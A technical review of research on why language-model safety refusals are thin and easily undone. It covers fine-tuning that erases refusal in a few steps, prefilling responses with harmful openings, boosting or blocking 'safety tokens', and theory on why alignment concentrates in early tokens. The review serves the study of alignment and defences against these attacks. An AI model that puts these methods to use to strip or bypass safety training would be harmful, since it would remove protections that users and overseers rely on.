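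Llama-2-7B trained with 1,000 safety examples started with a harmful score of about 21. Five steps of training on 100 harmful examples raised it to between 70 and 73, and 20 steps raised it to between 79 and 82. A model with the same chat training but no safety examples started at 63.3 and finished at 75.3 after training on the same harmful data. So within about five steps, the aligned model had lost nearly all of the advantage from its safety training.

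More safety data made refusal last longer. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the model trained on all 7,700 safety examples scored 64.0, compared with about 76 for the models trained on 1,000. The difference was larger after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, an ordinary task, where the scores were 29.7 with all the safety examples, 48.7 with a random 1,000 and 55.7 with none.

Hsiung and colleagues were mainly interested in the similarity between safety examples and later training data. For each later task, they selected the safety examples whose internal representations most or least resembled those of the task data. They suspected that similar data would use the same pathways inside the model, so later training would overwrite the weights that hold refusal. In the case they emphasise, they trained Llama-2-13B on 5,000 safety examples and then on dialogue summaries. The model scored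 80.3 when the safety examples were similar to the summaries and 70.0 when they were dissimilar.

Part of that gap was probably there before the later training. Averaged over the four tasks, the 13B models with similar safety data already scored 16.7 at the start, compared with 10.3 for those with dissimilar data. Among the 7B models with 5,000 safety examples, the one with similar data scored lower after harmful fine-tuning, at 67.0 compared with 69.7. At five steps, the models with 1,000 safety examples differed by only three points, which could easily be chance on a test of roughly 300 requests. The effect of the amount of safety data is much clearer than the effect of similarity. Either way, how quickly refusal disappears depends on how a model learned it, so we can't assume that the six steps measured in one model apply to others.

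### Why harmless training reaches refusal

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when nobody is trying to remove it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on several ordinary tasks. Its harmful compliance rose from 1.5 percent to 23.4 percent after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4 percent after database queries and 3.3 percent after school maths. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT was much more stable, starting at 1.8 percent and never exceeding 2.9 percent.

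If refusal is a thin gate, it is puzzling that unrelated training can undo it. Suppose refusal depends on 10 directions in the weight space of a model with 7 billion weights. On average, a random update would put only 10/7,000,000,000 of its squared length into those directions, or about 1.4 billionths. Unrelated training should therefore almost never affect refusal.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers an explanation based on curvature. Even if fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the gradient can turn towards them as the weights move. The paper defines these directions using the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. For a small change Δθ, the model's average KL divergence from its original predictions on safety data is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. A few directions dominate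 F, and even a short move along one of them does a lot of damage.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

The first term is perpendicular to the sensitive directions by assumption, but the second need not be.

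Suppose a model had only two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and refusal depended only on y. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy. At first the gradient has no y component, so training increases only x. Once x is above zero, the loss also falls as y increases, at a rate of cx, so training increases y too. After time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λy², it is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives this fourth-power law as a lower bound for the early part of training.

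The fourth-power law describes damage that is negligible for a while and then accelerates, and it applies to training that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions. Harmful examples push against refusal from the beginning, so y grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t². The law therefore doesn't explain the collapse in six steps.

The proof also assumes that the aligned model is optimal on the safety data and that the coupling between the two directions (c in the example) isn't zero. The paper calls the loss of alignment structurally inevitable under these conditions, but whether a given task meets them has to be tested.

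The experiments support only part of the theory. F was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory predicts. After full fine-tuning, the weight changes usually overlapped more with those directions if the data had made the model more harmful. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, but its overlap was not clearly higher than that of harmless data. With LoRA, overlap didn't clearly track harmfulness. The main experiments also didn't test the fourth-power rate or measure the coupling, which still takes too much computation to calculate. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or maths, the same Llama model had a harmfulness score of 1.10, so some ordinary training evidently doesn't weaken refusal.

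Harmless data may weaken refusal for the simpler reason that every example in an ordinary instruction dataset shows a model doing what the user asked rather than refusing. Qi and colleagues also suspect that the first tokens contribute to the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

These results suggest that refusal is fragile as well as thin. A mechanism is thin if changing only a few things disables it, and fragile if many different kinds of change disable it. A thin mechanism could still last a long time if ordinary training rarely touched it.

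### Losing access without losing knowledge

A few fine-tuning steps seem too few to erase everything a model learned from extensive safety training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the model keeps the underlying knowledge and loses only "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its safety score fell from 100 to 0 percent. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent.

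Refusal returned just as easily in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After training on 100 ordinary examples had broken refusal, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. When the model had been trained on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Quick recovery fits the idea that only the link between request and refusal had broken. But refusing may be so easy to learn that ten examples would teach it to any model. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to give the same ten refusals to a model that had never learned to refuse.

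Zheng and colleagues tested their idea more carefully with invented facts. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them, then taught it about 20,000 more people. Within the first 150 steps of this second task, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To check whether the model still had the facts, they retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent, and repeating the test at the end of the second task still gave 96 percent. The retraining data didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept them. The first 150 steps had also changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the original question training, as if they were mostly undoing it.

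*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a loss can happen so fast, again using facts rather than refusals. The researchers trained a transformer on two sets of biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

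In the simplified model, the internal representations of all facts share a common component of strength α. When the model trains on n new facts, the error they share moves every representation with weight α, while the error specific to each fact moves that fact's representation with weight only 1/n. With α at 0.5 and 1,000 new facts, the common push is 500 times stronger. It shifts all the old facts together, which hides their answers but barely changes their positions relative to each other. Later, the shift also interferes with the new facts, because normalisation keeps each representation at a fixed length, so a larger common component leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. Training then reverses the shift, and the old answers reappear. Subtracting the shift also removed the collapse in the transformer. The slow decline at the end comes instead from changes to individual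 facts that erase them.

Harmful requests probably have a lot in common, as do the openings of compliant answers, so harmful fine-tuning could plausibly cause a common shift of this kind. If it does, the embedding drift Huang and colleagues measured could be large without erasing what the model learned about refusing.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general reason that safety training is easy to undo, called elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a compressor of all its training data. In its theorem, a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about a million times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. But the theorem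 assumes the model learned all the data together, while real models train on one dataset after another, and the order can matter.

Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. They saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones (forward) and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On the safety data, though, the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 compared with 0.2327. The loss might also have been lower only because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

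In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop in safety was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The result on safe examples conflicts with Hsiung and colleagues' finding that more safety data left models safer after harmful fine-tuning. The disagreement may come from the different training mixtures, since Hsiung's group combined the safety data with a large amount of ordinary chat.

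### Fast compared with what?

Step counts from different papers are not directly comparable because the amount of harmful data in each step varies. Qi and colleagues undid refusal in six steps. In *Vaccine*, the alignment loss took about 1,500 steps to start rising, but the batches were smaller and only a tenth of the data was harmful. The training method also matters. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training one version of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 ordinary examples raised harmful compliance from zero to 72.4 percent with full fine-tuning, but only to 0.1 percent with LoRA.

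The same paper compared the loss of refusal with the loss of other abilities. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised harmful compliance in a Llama model from zero to 85.7 percent. In a version trained on science questions, it lowered accuracy on those questions only from 90.9 to 77.4 percent. Refusal was much more fragile, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the original model already scored 92.6 percent on the science questions. That ability therefore came from earlier training, not from a short course of fine-tuning like the one that strengthened refusal. The 100 examples also lowered the safety-trained model's score on a broad knowledge test from 66.5 to 52.5 percent, which suggests they did a lot of general damage.

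For the gate account, the more important comparison is with learning something new. Removing refusal in six steps is evidence of an existing capability only if the same model would need many more steps to learn an unfamiliar skill with answers of similar length. None of these refusal studies includes that control. The never-aligned models in *Vaccine* and in Hsiung and colleagues' work show how harmful data affect a model with no refusals to lose, but they too learned about dangerous subjects in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare forward and backward training between versions of one model, and neither direction requires a new skill.

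The biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to the control because it compares a fast loss of access with a much slower loss of knowledge in the same model, but it concerns facts, not refusal. Riché and colleagues used a cipher, which was an unfamiliar skill, but they taught it to a different model in a different way, so it can't serve as the control either.

A good test would also include a harmless behavior that the model is already capable of but doesn't normally show, such as answering in capital letters. If the model took about as many steps to start complying as to start answering in capitals, and far fewer than to learn the new skill, harmful fine-tuning would probably be selecting among existing behaviors. That would support the claim that the capability is intact, but not that refusal is a small switch.

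## Which tokens of a response carry refusal

The gate account predicts that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Harmful fine-tuning gave this some support, since six steps of it changed a model's predictions most at the start of the response. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once. A cleaner test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the text that the model continues.

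### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Lyu and colleagues state this as two conditions. The aligned model's predictions closely match the responses in its safety training data up to some early position, and they closely match the base model's predictions beyond some later position.

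Qi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Suppose safety training reduced the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but left the later predictions unchanged. The whole answer would also have zero probability, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the model would look perfectly safe in a test consisting only of harmful questions. But if the first token appeared for some other reason, the model would finish the answer as readily as it did before the training.

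### Refusal phrases

Refusals tend to start with the same few words. On Qi and colleagues' test set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of these phrases alone by giving them to base models as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of a response for the model to continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

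| Start of the response | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In base models, two words of refusal remove most of the harmful answers, and a longer phrase removes nearly all of them. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot do something usually don't do it. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect just by making these phrases likely.

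That doesn't prove it works this way. The experiment also skips the harder part of refusing, which is telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A base model forced to start with "I cannot" would probably also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe.

The exact wording seems to matter less than these figures suggest. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, found apology or regret in 14 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 61 percent for Qwen3-32B. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the reasons for refusing, without the statement of refusal. These models were about as safe as models trained on the full refusals, and they wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Cutting the reasons to a single sentence made little difference. So a response can open with a reason instead of a stock phrase and still keep the model from giving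 a harmful answer.

### Safety tokens

Another way to find the tokens that carry refusal is to search the whole vocabulary. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful requests, then ran both this aligned model and its base version over the responses. For each token in the vocabulary, they subtracted the base model's probability from the aligned model's at every position and averaged the differences. They call the 50 tokens with the largest averages "safety tokens". The top ten are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

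They then changed the probabilities of these 50 tokens while the model was writing, and did the same with 50 random tokens for comparison. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Change | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Made more likely | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Blocked | 41.5 | 34.0 |

Boosting the safety tokens nearly eliminated harmful answers, but blocking them raised the rate of harmful answers by only eight points. The tokens are therefore enough to produce a refusal, but the model mostly doesn't need them. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety relies on a limited set of tokens, which fits the boosting result better than the blocking result. They identify the model as Qwen2.5-7B, which is their base model. If that is right, the boosting result mainly repeats what the refusal phrases showed, that a base model can continue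 a refusal once something starts it.

The random tokens are also a weak control. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so making 50 random ones somewhat more likely, or blocking them, would affect hardly any text, whereas commas and the word "I" are very common. A better control would use 50 equally common tokens unrelated to refusal.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the safety tokens while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems mixed with harmful examples. As training went on, the average probability of these tokens on separate harmful requests fell, and so did the share of safe answers. Refusals consist largely of these words, so we would expect both to fall in any model that stops refusing. The decline is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the tokens caused the loss of safety. It also can't show where in the response the loss occurred, because the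 method averages over positions.

### Harmful answers already under way

The converse of the refusal-phrase test is to make an aligned model continue a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 to generate harmful answers to their 330 requests, placed the first few tokens of each answer at the start of Llama-2-7B-Chat's response, and let the model continue.

| Tokens of the harmful answer in place | Harmful answers (%) |
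|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 56.1 |
| 40 | 57.0 |
| 80 | 48.2 |
| 160 | 47.9 |

About three quarters of the rise comes with the first five tokens, and the rate levels off after 20, as shallow alignment predicts. If refusal depended equally on every part of a response, five tokens out of several hundred should have made little difference.

Still, at every length, at least 43 percent of the answers did not receive the judge's worst rating, the only one counted as harmful here. Some safety may therefore remain past the opening. It's hard to say how much, because even the base model gave harmful answers only 68.6 percent of the time when it had no harmful text to continue. The fairest comparison would be the base model continuing the same harmful text.

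Later models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. When a response already began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates fell from about 100 percent to below 10 percent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25 percent at 100 tokens. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how harmful each answer was, while Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". Under the phrase search, an answer that drifted into harmless generalities would count as a failure to refuse.

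A model that continues a harmful answer may never have learned to refuse partway through a response, or it may have learned to do so too weakly to override the influence of the text already there. Prefilling can't distinguish these explanations, because the model complies in both cases.

A useful test would prevent a refusal without supplying any harmful text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) comes close to this using WMDP, a set of questions that test hazardous knowledge. Models refused a substantial share of the questions when they had to answer in their own words. When the same questions came with a list of options, the most likely next token was almost always one of the option letters, even for questions the models usually refused in the open-ended format. The models also chose the right option about as often on those questions as on ones they never refused.

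Here the model had not begun a harmful answer that could outweigh a refusal, and it clearly still had the knowledge needed to pick the right option. But the prompt had changed along with the opening token, and naming a letter is easier and less dangerous than explaining a procedure, so a model might reasonably treat it as a different request. The result is better evidence that knowledge survives safety training than that refusal depends on the first token.

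### Divergence at each position

The KL divergence between the predictions of an aligned model and its base version can reveal differences too small to change whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues measured it at every token of harmful answers from GPT-3.5, using aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. At each position, both versions received the same request and the same preceding text. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

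The same training effect can produce very different divergences at different positions, so the divergences don't reliably show where safety training had an effect. Suppose safety training raised the log-odds of refusing by 5 at every position. At the start of a response, the base model might refuse with a probability of 27 percent, which is log-odds of −1. Training would raise this to 98 percent, and the divergence would be about 1.2. In the middle of a harmful answer, the log-odds of a sudden refusal might be −10. Training would raise its probability from 0.005 percent to 0.7 percent, and the divergence would be only 0.027, about 45 times smaller. The model would look shallowly aligned even though training had changed the log-odds of refusing equally at every position.

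Lyu and colleagues measured how strongly the preceding text determines the next token in base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They describe probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. Such probabilities still leave considerable room for two models to disagree about later tokens, so predictability can explain only part of the low divergence.

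The decline does not seem specific to safety, since it appears no weaker in harmless responses. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between aligned and base models also fade outside safety as a response gets longer. Bach and colleagues compared harmful and harmless contexts directly and describe the divergence as declining over roughly the first 20 tokens, from about 1.8 to 0.5 in harmful contexts. Much of the pattern may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, which teaches a model how to begin an answer of any kind.

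The choice of comparison model also matters. A chat model differs from its base version in tone, formatting and how readily it follows instructions, and all of these add to the divergence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The model's predictions differed sharply from the base model's starting at the first token, but so did those of an unaligned counterpart. When the paper compared the aligned and unaligned models, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announces the decision, and then faded. Early tokens therefore matter because a model usually commits to answering or refusing there, and if training moves that decision, the peak moves too.

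Another problem is that a different model wrote the harmful answers. An aligned model would almost never have produced them itself, so its predictions on them may mostly reflect how such a document would continue, rather than how the model would respond on its own.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B write its own harmful responses to 500 requests. They compared its predictions with those of an identical copy whose prompt also contained a safety instruction. Their predictions diverged most within the first 10 tokens, and the divergence decayed after the 30th, so the early peak doesn't depend on text from another model.

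This result also weakens the usual interpretation of that pattern, which is that safety training reached the early tokens and missed the later ones. The two copies had the same weights, so that can't explain the fading here. The instruction stayed in the prompt, but its influence shrank once a harmful answer was under way, as one would expect if the harmful text outweighed it. However, an instruction to a very small model may work differently from safety training.

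Fu and colleagues separated the effect of a token's position from the effect of the token itself. Openings such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly" had more divergence than their position alone would explain, as did the word "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. A title or bold heading often begins a set of instructions, so writing one may be another way of starting to comply.

### Tokens the base model still prefers

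Formatting also stands out in Bach and colleagues' search for signs that safety training was incomplete. They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does, given the same preceding text. They counted these tokens at each position, both for harmful requests followed by the start of a compliant answer and for ordinary instructions.

| Position in the response | Harmful contexts | Harmless contexts |
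|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the 15th token | 35 | 25 |

The most frequent base-favoured tokens were the end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and other punctuation, along with a few ordinary words such as "Why" and "Make". Explicitly harmful words were not prominent. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training changes a model's style as well as its willingness to help, and that this change is incomplete at later positions, especially in harmful contexts.

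However, the count doesn't really measure unfinished training. Probabilities add up to 1 in both models, so if the aligned model makes any token likelier than the base model does, it must make others less likely, and those are base-favoured by definition. Any aligned model that differs from its base version will therefore have some. In the example at the start of this report, "Sure" is base-favoured because safety training succeeded in making it less likely.

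The gap between harmful and harmless contexts is also hard to interpret. Only the harmful contexts contained a supplied opening, so the extra tokens may come from the awkward opening rather than the harmful subject. The two models also came from different releases, Llama-3.1-8B for the base and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the aligned model, so some of their differences may have nothing to do with alignment. The counts fell by 22 percent in harmful contexts and 17 percent in harmless ones, which suggests that much of the decline isn't specific to safety.

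In their next experiment, Bach and colleagues further lowered the logits of the base-favoured tokens at each step of a response, in proportion to the gap between the two models. In effect, this exaggerates the changes alignment had already made. When a response already began with four tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by no more than two points.

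If alignment had taught the model nothing about these positions, the experiment would have had no difference to exaggerate. In the earlier example, training raised the log-odds of a refusal mid-answer from −10 to −5, which left its probability at 0.7 percent. The same increase again would bring the log-odds to zero and the probability to 50 percent. The experiment therefore suggests that the model had learned something about refusing after a harmful opening, but that the opening outweighed what it had learned.

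The fifth token of a response is still early, so the result is weak evidence about the hundredth. The method also raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, compared with a normal range of 0.5 to 1.8. At that divergence, some continuations may have been harmless because they were incoherent, and benchmarks on ordinary questions wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

### Reopening the response

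Zhang and colleagues found a way to restore refusals far into a response. In chat models, a short marker called the assistant header shows where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. When the researchers inserted this header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the models often broke off and refused. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 0.4 percent of the requests in one test set without the extra header and 90.8 percent with it. On three other sets, the rate rose from at most 1.3 percent to between 79.2 and 93.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to over 95 percent.

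The harmful text was still in the context when the models refused, so its presence alone doesn't overpower refusal. But the header had put the models at the beginning of a turn again. The result fits shallow alignment well, because it suggests that refusal remains available but mostly acts when a response begins. It is weaker evidence that the models had learned to refuse mid-response, since they were starting a new turn.

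The method worked better on models with stronger safety training and less well on a distilled DeepSeek model, which makes it more likely that the header draws on learned refusals. Even in the DeepSeek model, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones almost perfectly from the model's internal activations at the inserted header. But a model might learn to recognise harmful text from pretraining alone, without becoming disposed to refuse it. Measuring how much safety training contributed would require running the same classifier on a model that had learned the chat format but never learned to refuse.

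## Why training changes mainly the first tokens

Safety training mostly affects the start of a response, and researchers disagree about why. Young attributes this to the harm horizon, the point after which no token can change the harm score. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to how predictable a refusal is once it has begun. Qi and colleagues add that safety training rarely includes responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. If any of them is right, training puts little pressure on the model to lose its ability to write harmful text, so we would expect that ability to remain intact behind a gate.

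### Expected harm, token by token

Young studies training that minimises

λ × (expected harm) + (KL divergence from the base model)

Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. This is the RLHF objective with a harm score in place of a reward.

Let hₜ be the expected harm of the full response given its first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish it. Each new token can raise or lower hₜ, but the average of its possible next values equals its current value, because hₜ already averages over everything that might come next. Such a sequence is a martingale, as is a gambler's money in a fair game.

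Suppose the first token is either "refuse", with probability 0.3, or "comply", with probability 0.7, and that complying always ends in harm and refusing never does. Expected harm starts at 0.7. After the first token, it is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it complies, and the average weighted by probability is still 0.7.

Young defines the harm information at position t, written Iₜ, as the average squared change in expected harm when token t is added. It measures how much of the uncertainty about harm that token resolves. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information at all positions adds up to the total variance of harm. In the example, the first token's harm information is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. That is the whole variance, so the later tokens have zero harm information.

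Now suppose that after "comply", the model can still turn back at the second token with probability 0.1 and avoid harm. Expected harm starts at 0.63 and becomes 0 after "refuse" or 0.9 after "comply". The first token's harm information is 0.3 × 0.63² + 0.7 × 0.27², or 0.170. The model reaches the second choice with probability 0.7, and the variance there is 0.1 × 0.9, so the second token's harm information is 0.063. The two add up to 0.233, the variance of an outcome with probability 0.63.

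### From harm information to gradients

The score function of a token is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. It gives the direction of weight change that makes the token more likely. By a standard identity, the gradient of expected harm is an average over the model's responses, where each response contributes its harm times the sum of its tokens' score functions.

Young rewrites the harm in this product as its average plus the change in expected harm at each position, and multiplies out. Almost every term averages to zero. A change at an earlier position is already fixed when the model draws a later token, and that token's score function averages to zero. A change at a later position averages to zero itself, because expected harm is a martingale. The only terms left pair each token with the change that it causes, so position t contributes

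Gₜ = average of Cov(hₜ, score function of token t)

The covariance compares the possible tokens at position t, and the average runs over everything the model might have written before it.

If every possible token at a position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position adds nothing to the gradient. This is true of every position past the harm horizon. In the example, the horizon is the first token if complying always ends in harm, and the second token if the model can still refuse after starting to comply.

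Tokens before the horizon can also have small gradients. Young proves that the gradient Gₜ has length at most √(Iₜ × F), where Iₜ is the harm information and F is an upper bound on how strongly the token probabilities respond to the weights. Dividing the harm information by 100 therefore divides the maximum length by 10. If each choice in the example has its own logit, the gradient has length 0.189 for the choice to comply and 0.063 for the choice to turn back.

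Young also derives how far the trained model should end up from the base model. For small λ, the KL divergence between them at each position is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ, so predictions don't change at positions without harm information. This would explain why aligned and base models differ mostly in the first few tokens, if those tokens carry most of the harm information.

### How early harm becomes certain

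Harm is rarely certain after a few tokens. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so a response that begins "Sure, here is" can still become a refusal. *Kelp* (2025), a paper on monitoring responses while a model writes them, used the language model Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each sample. That word was among the first ten tokens in only 1.25 percent of the samples, so in the rest, a model that stopped after ten tokens would have written nothing harmful.

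The harm horizon can, however, come before or after the first harmful word. If a model almost never refuses after "Sure, here is", harm is nearly certain well before that word, and the tokens in between carry very little harm information. Harm can also stay uncertain past the first harmful word if it depends on whether later details make the answer usable.

The first few tokens of a refusal seem to determine much of what follows, since starting with "I cannot" was enough to prevent most harmful answers from base models. Harmful openings are harder to interpret. In the prefill tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful continuations about half the time, whether the prefill was 10 or 160 tokens long. Perhaps each response could still have gone either way, or perhaps half the requests always led to harmful answers and the other half never did. Telling these apart would require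 sampling many continuations of the same opening.

Even a little harm information greatly changes the ideal result of training. With harm in place of reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the base probability of each complete response by exp(−λ × harm) and rescales. This confirms that Young's conclusion about tokens past the harm horizon holds for every λ, not just small ones.

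Before the horizon, the result is different. In the example, the base model refuses at once with probability 0.3, complies and then turns back with probability 0.07, and causes harm with probability 0.63. If λ is 5, the probability of harm falls to 0.004 before rescaling. The ideal model would refuse at once 80 percent of the time, and if it started to comply, it would turn back 94 percent of the time. On text that starts by complying, its KL divergence from the base model would be 0.54 at the first token and 1.96 at the second. In real aligned models, the divergence is instead highest at the start.

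Young's theorem explains why RLHF wouldn't teach a model to stop an answer once the harm is done. It doesn't explain why aligned models so often continue after five tokens of a harmful answer, when stopping would still reduce the harm. The result for small λ can't explain this either, because it describes models that barely differ from their base versions. Safety training has to change a model much more than that, from one that usually complies to one that almost always refuses.

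### Openings that training never reaches

Qi and colleagues' explanation fits this case better. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write responses that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on responses it wrote itself. Once it starts nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would write after one.

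In the example, the gradient on the choice to turn back has size P(comply) × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.063 at the start of training. Suppose training reduces the probability of complying at the first token to 1 percent. The gradient is then 0.0009, 70 times smaller, although the model is no more likely to turn back than before. The probability of turning back would take a very long time to reach the ideal 94 percent.

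Young concludes that standard alignment objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well one optimises them. This is true for tokens past the harm horizon. For tokens before it, the objective does favour switching to a refusal after a harmful opening, but alignment stays shallow because training rarely includes such openings. More data or longer training could help in principle, especially if the data included them.

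### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the objective. Training takes harmful openings from a separate collection, rather than from the model's own output, and penalises the model for giving low probability to tokens that would begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". Past the harm horizon, a penalty of strength β ideally adds β to the log-odds of turning back. The harm penalty had the same effect in the example, where a λ of 5 raised the probability of turning back from 0.1 to 0.94.

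Suppose the base model would turn back with probability 0.01, which is log-odds of about −4.6. Setting β to 5 raises the log-odds to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, with a KL divergence of about 2.1 from the base model at that position. If the base probability were one in a million, β would have to be 13.8 to raise it to one half.

The penalty can also weaken with depth, which weakens the protection. If β starts at 5 and shrinks by 1 percent with each token, it is about 1.85 at the hundredth token, which would raise a probability of 0.01 to only 0.06. Keeping β constant avoids this, but the total divergence from the base model then grows with the length of the response. Young expects the model to lose some fluency or knowledge as a result.

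This describes the ideal probabilities, and Young doesn't train a model to see how closely it can match them. A real network may not be able to learn to turn back from every kind of harmful opening. Turning back can also sometimes be worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

### Refusals the base model can already finish

Lyu and colleagues explain shallow alignment without referring to harm. They call a model autoregressively consistent with a set of texts if, for any small ε > 0, each text has a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Their standard example is code, because syntax often leaves few ways to continue. They assume that base models are autoregressively consistent with both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety training data.

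The proof relies on softmax probabilities barely changing with the logits when one token has nearly all the probability. The Jacobian measures this change as a matrix of the rates at which each token's probability changes with each logit. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most √(1 − p²), where p is the probability of the actual next token. If p is above 1 − ε, this is less than √(2ε).

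The gradient on the weights must then be small too, as long as the logits aren't too sensitive to the weights. Lyu and colleagues apply this argument to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A training step hardly changes the predictions for late tokens, so the model is still confident about them at the next step and their gradients stay small.

The theorem needs probabilities close to 1, but the probabilities measured in base models levelled off at around 0.5. The paper treats these measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, but the proof doesn't cover that version. With p at 0.99, the upper bound on the size of the Jacobian is 0.14. With p at 0.5, the bound is 0.87, which is uninformative because the size of a softmax Jacobian never exceeds 0.5. By the p − 1 formula, a token with probability 0.5 still has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 on its logit, half that of a completely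 unexpected token. A long refusal can contain hundreds of such tokens, although their gradients may partly cancel.

The theorem also limits how far training may move the weights. Suppose the base model is 99 percent confident at late positions, and its predictions there may change by at most 0.05, measured as the length of the change in the probability vector. If early logits respond to the weights no more strongly than late ones, the same limit keeps early predictions from changing by more than about 0.10, which is far too little to turn a compliant model into one that refuses. The theorem may therefore guarantee stable late predictions only when the weights move so little that early predictions are nearly fixed as well.

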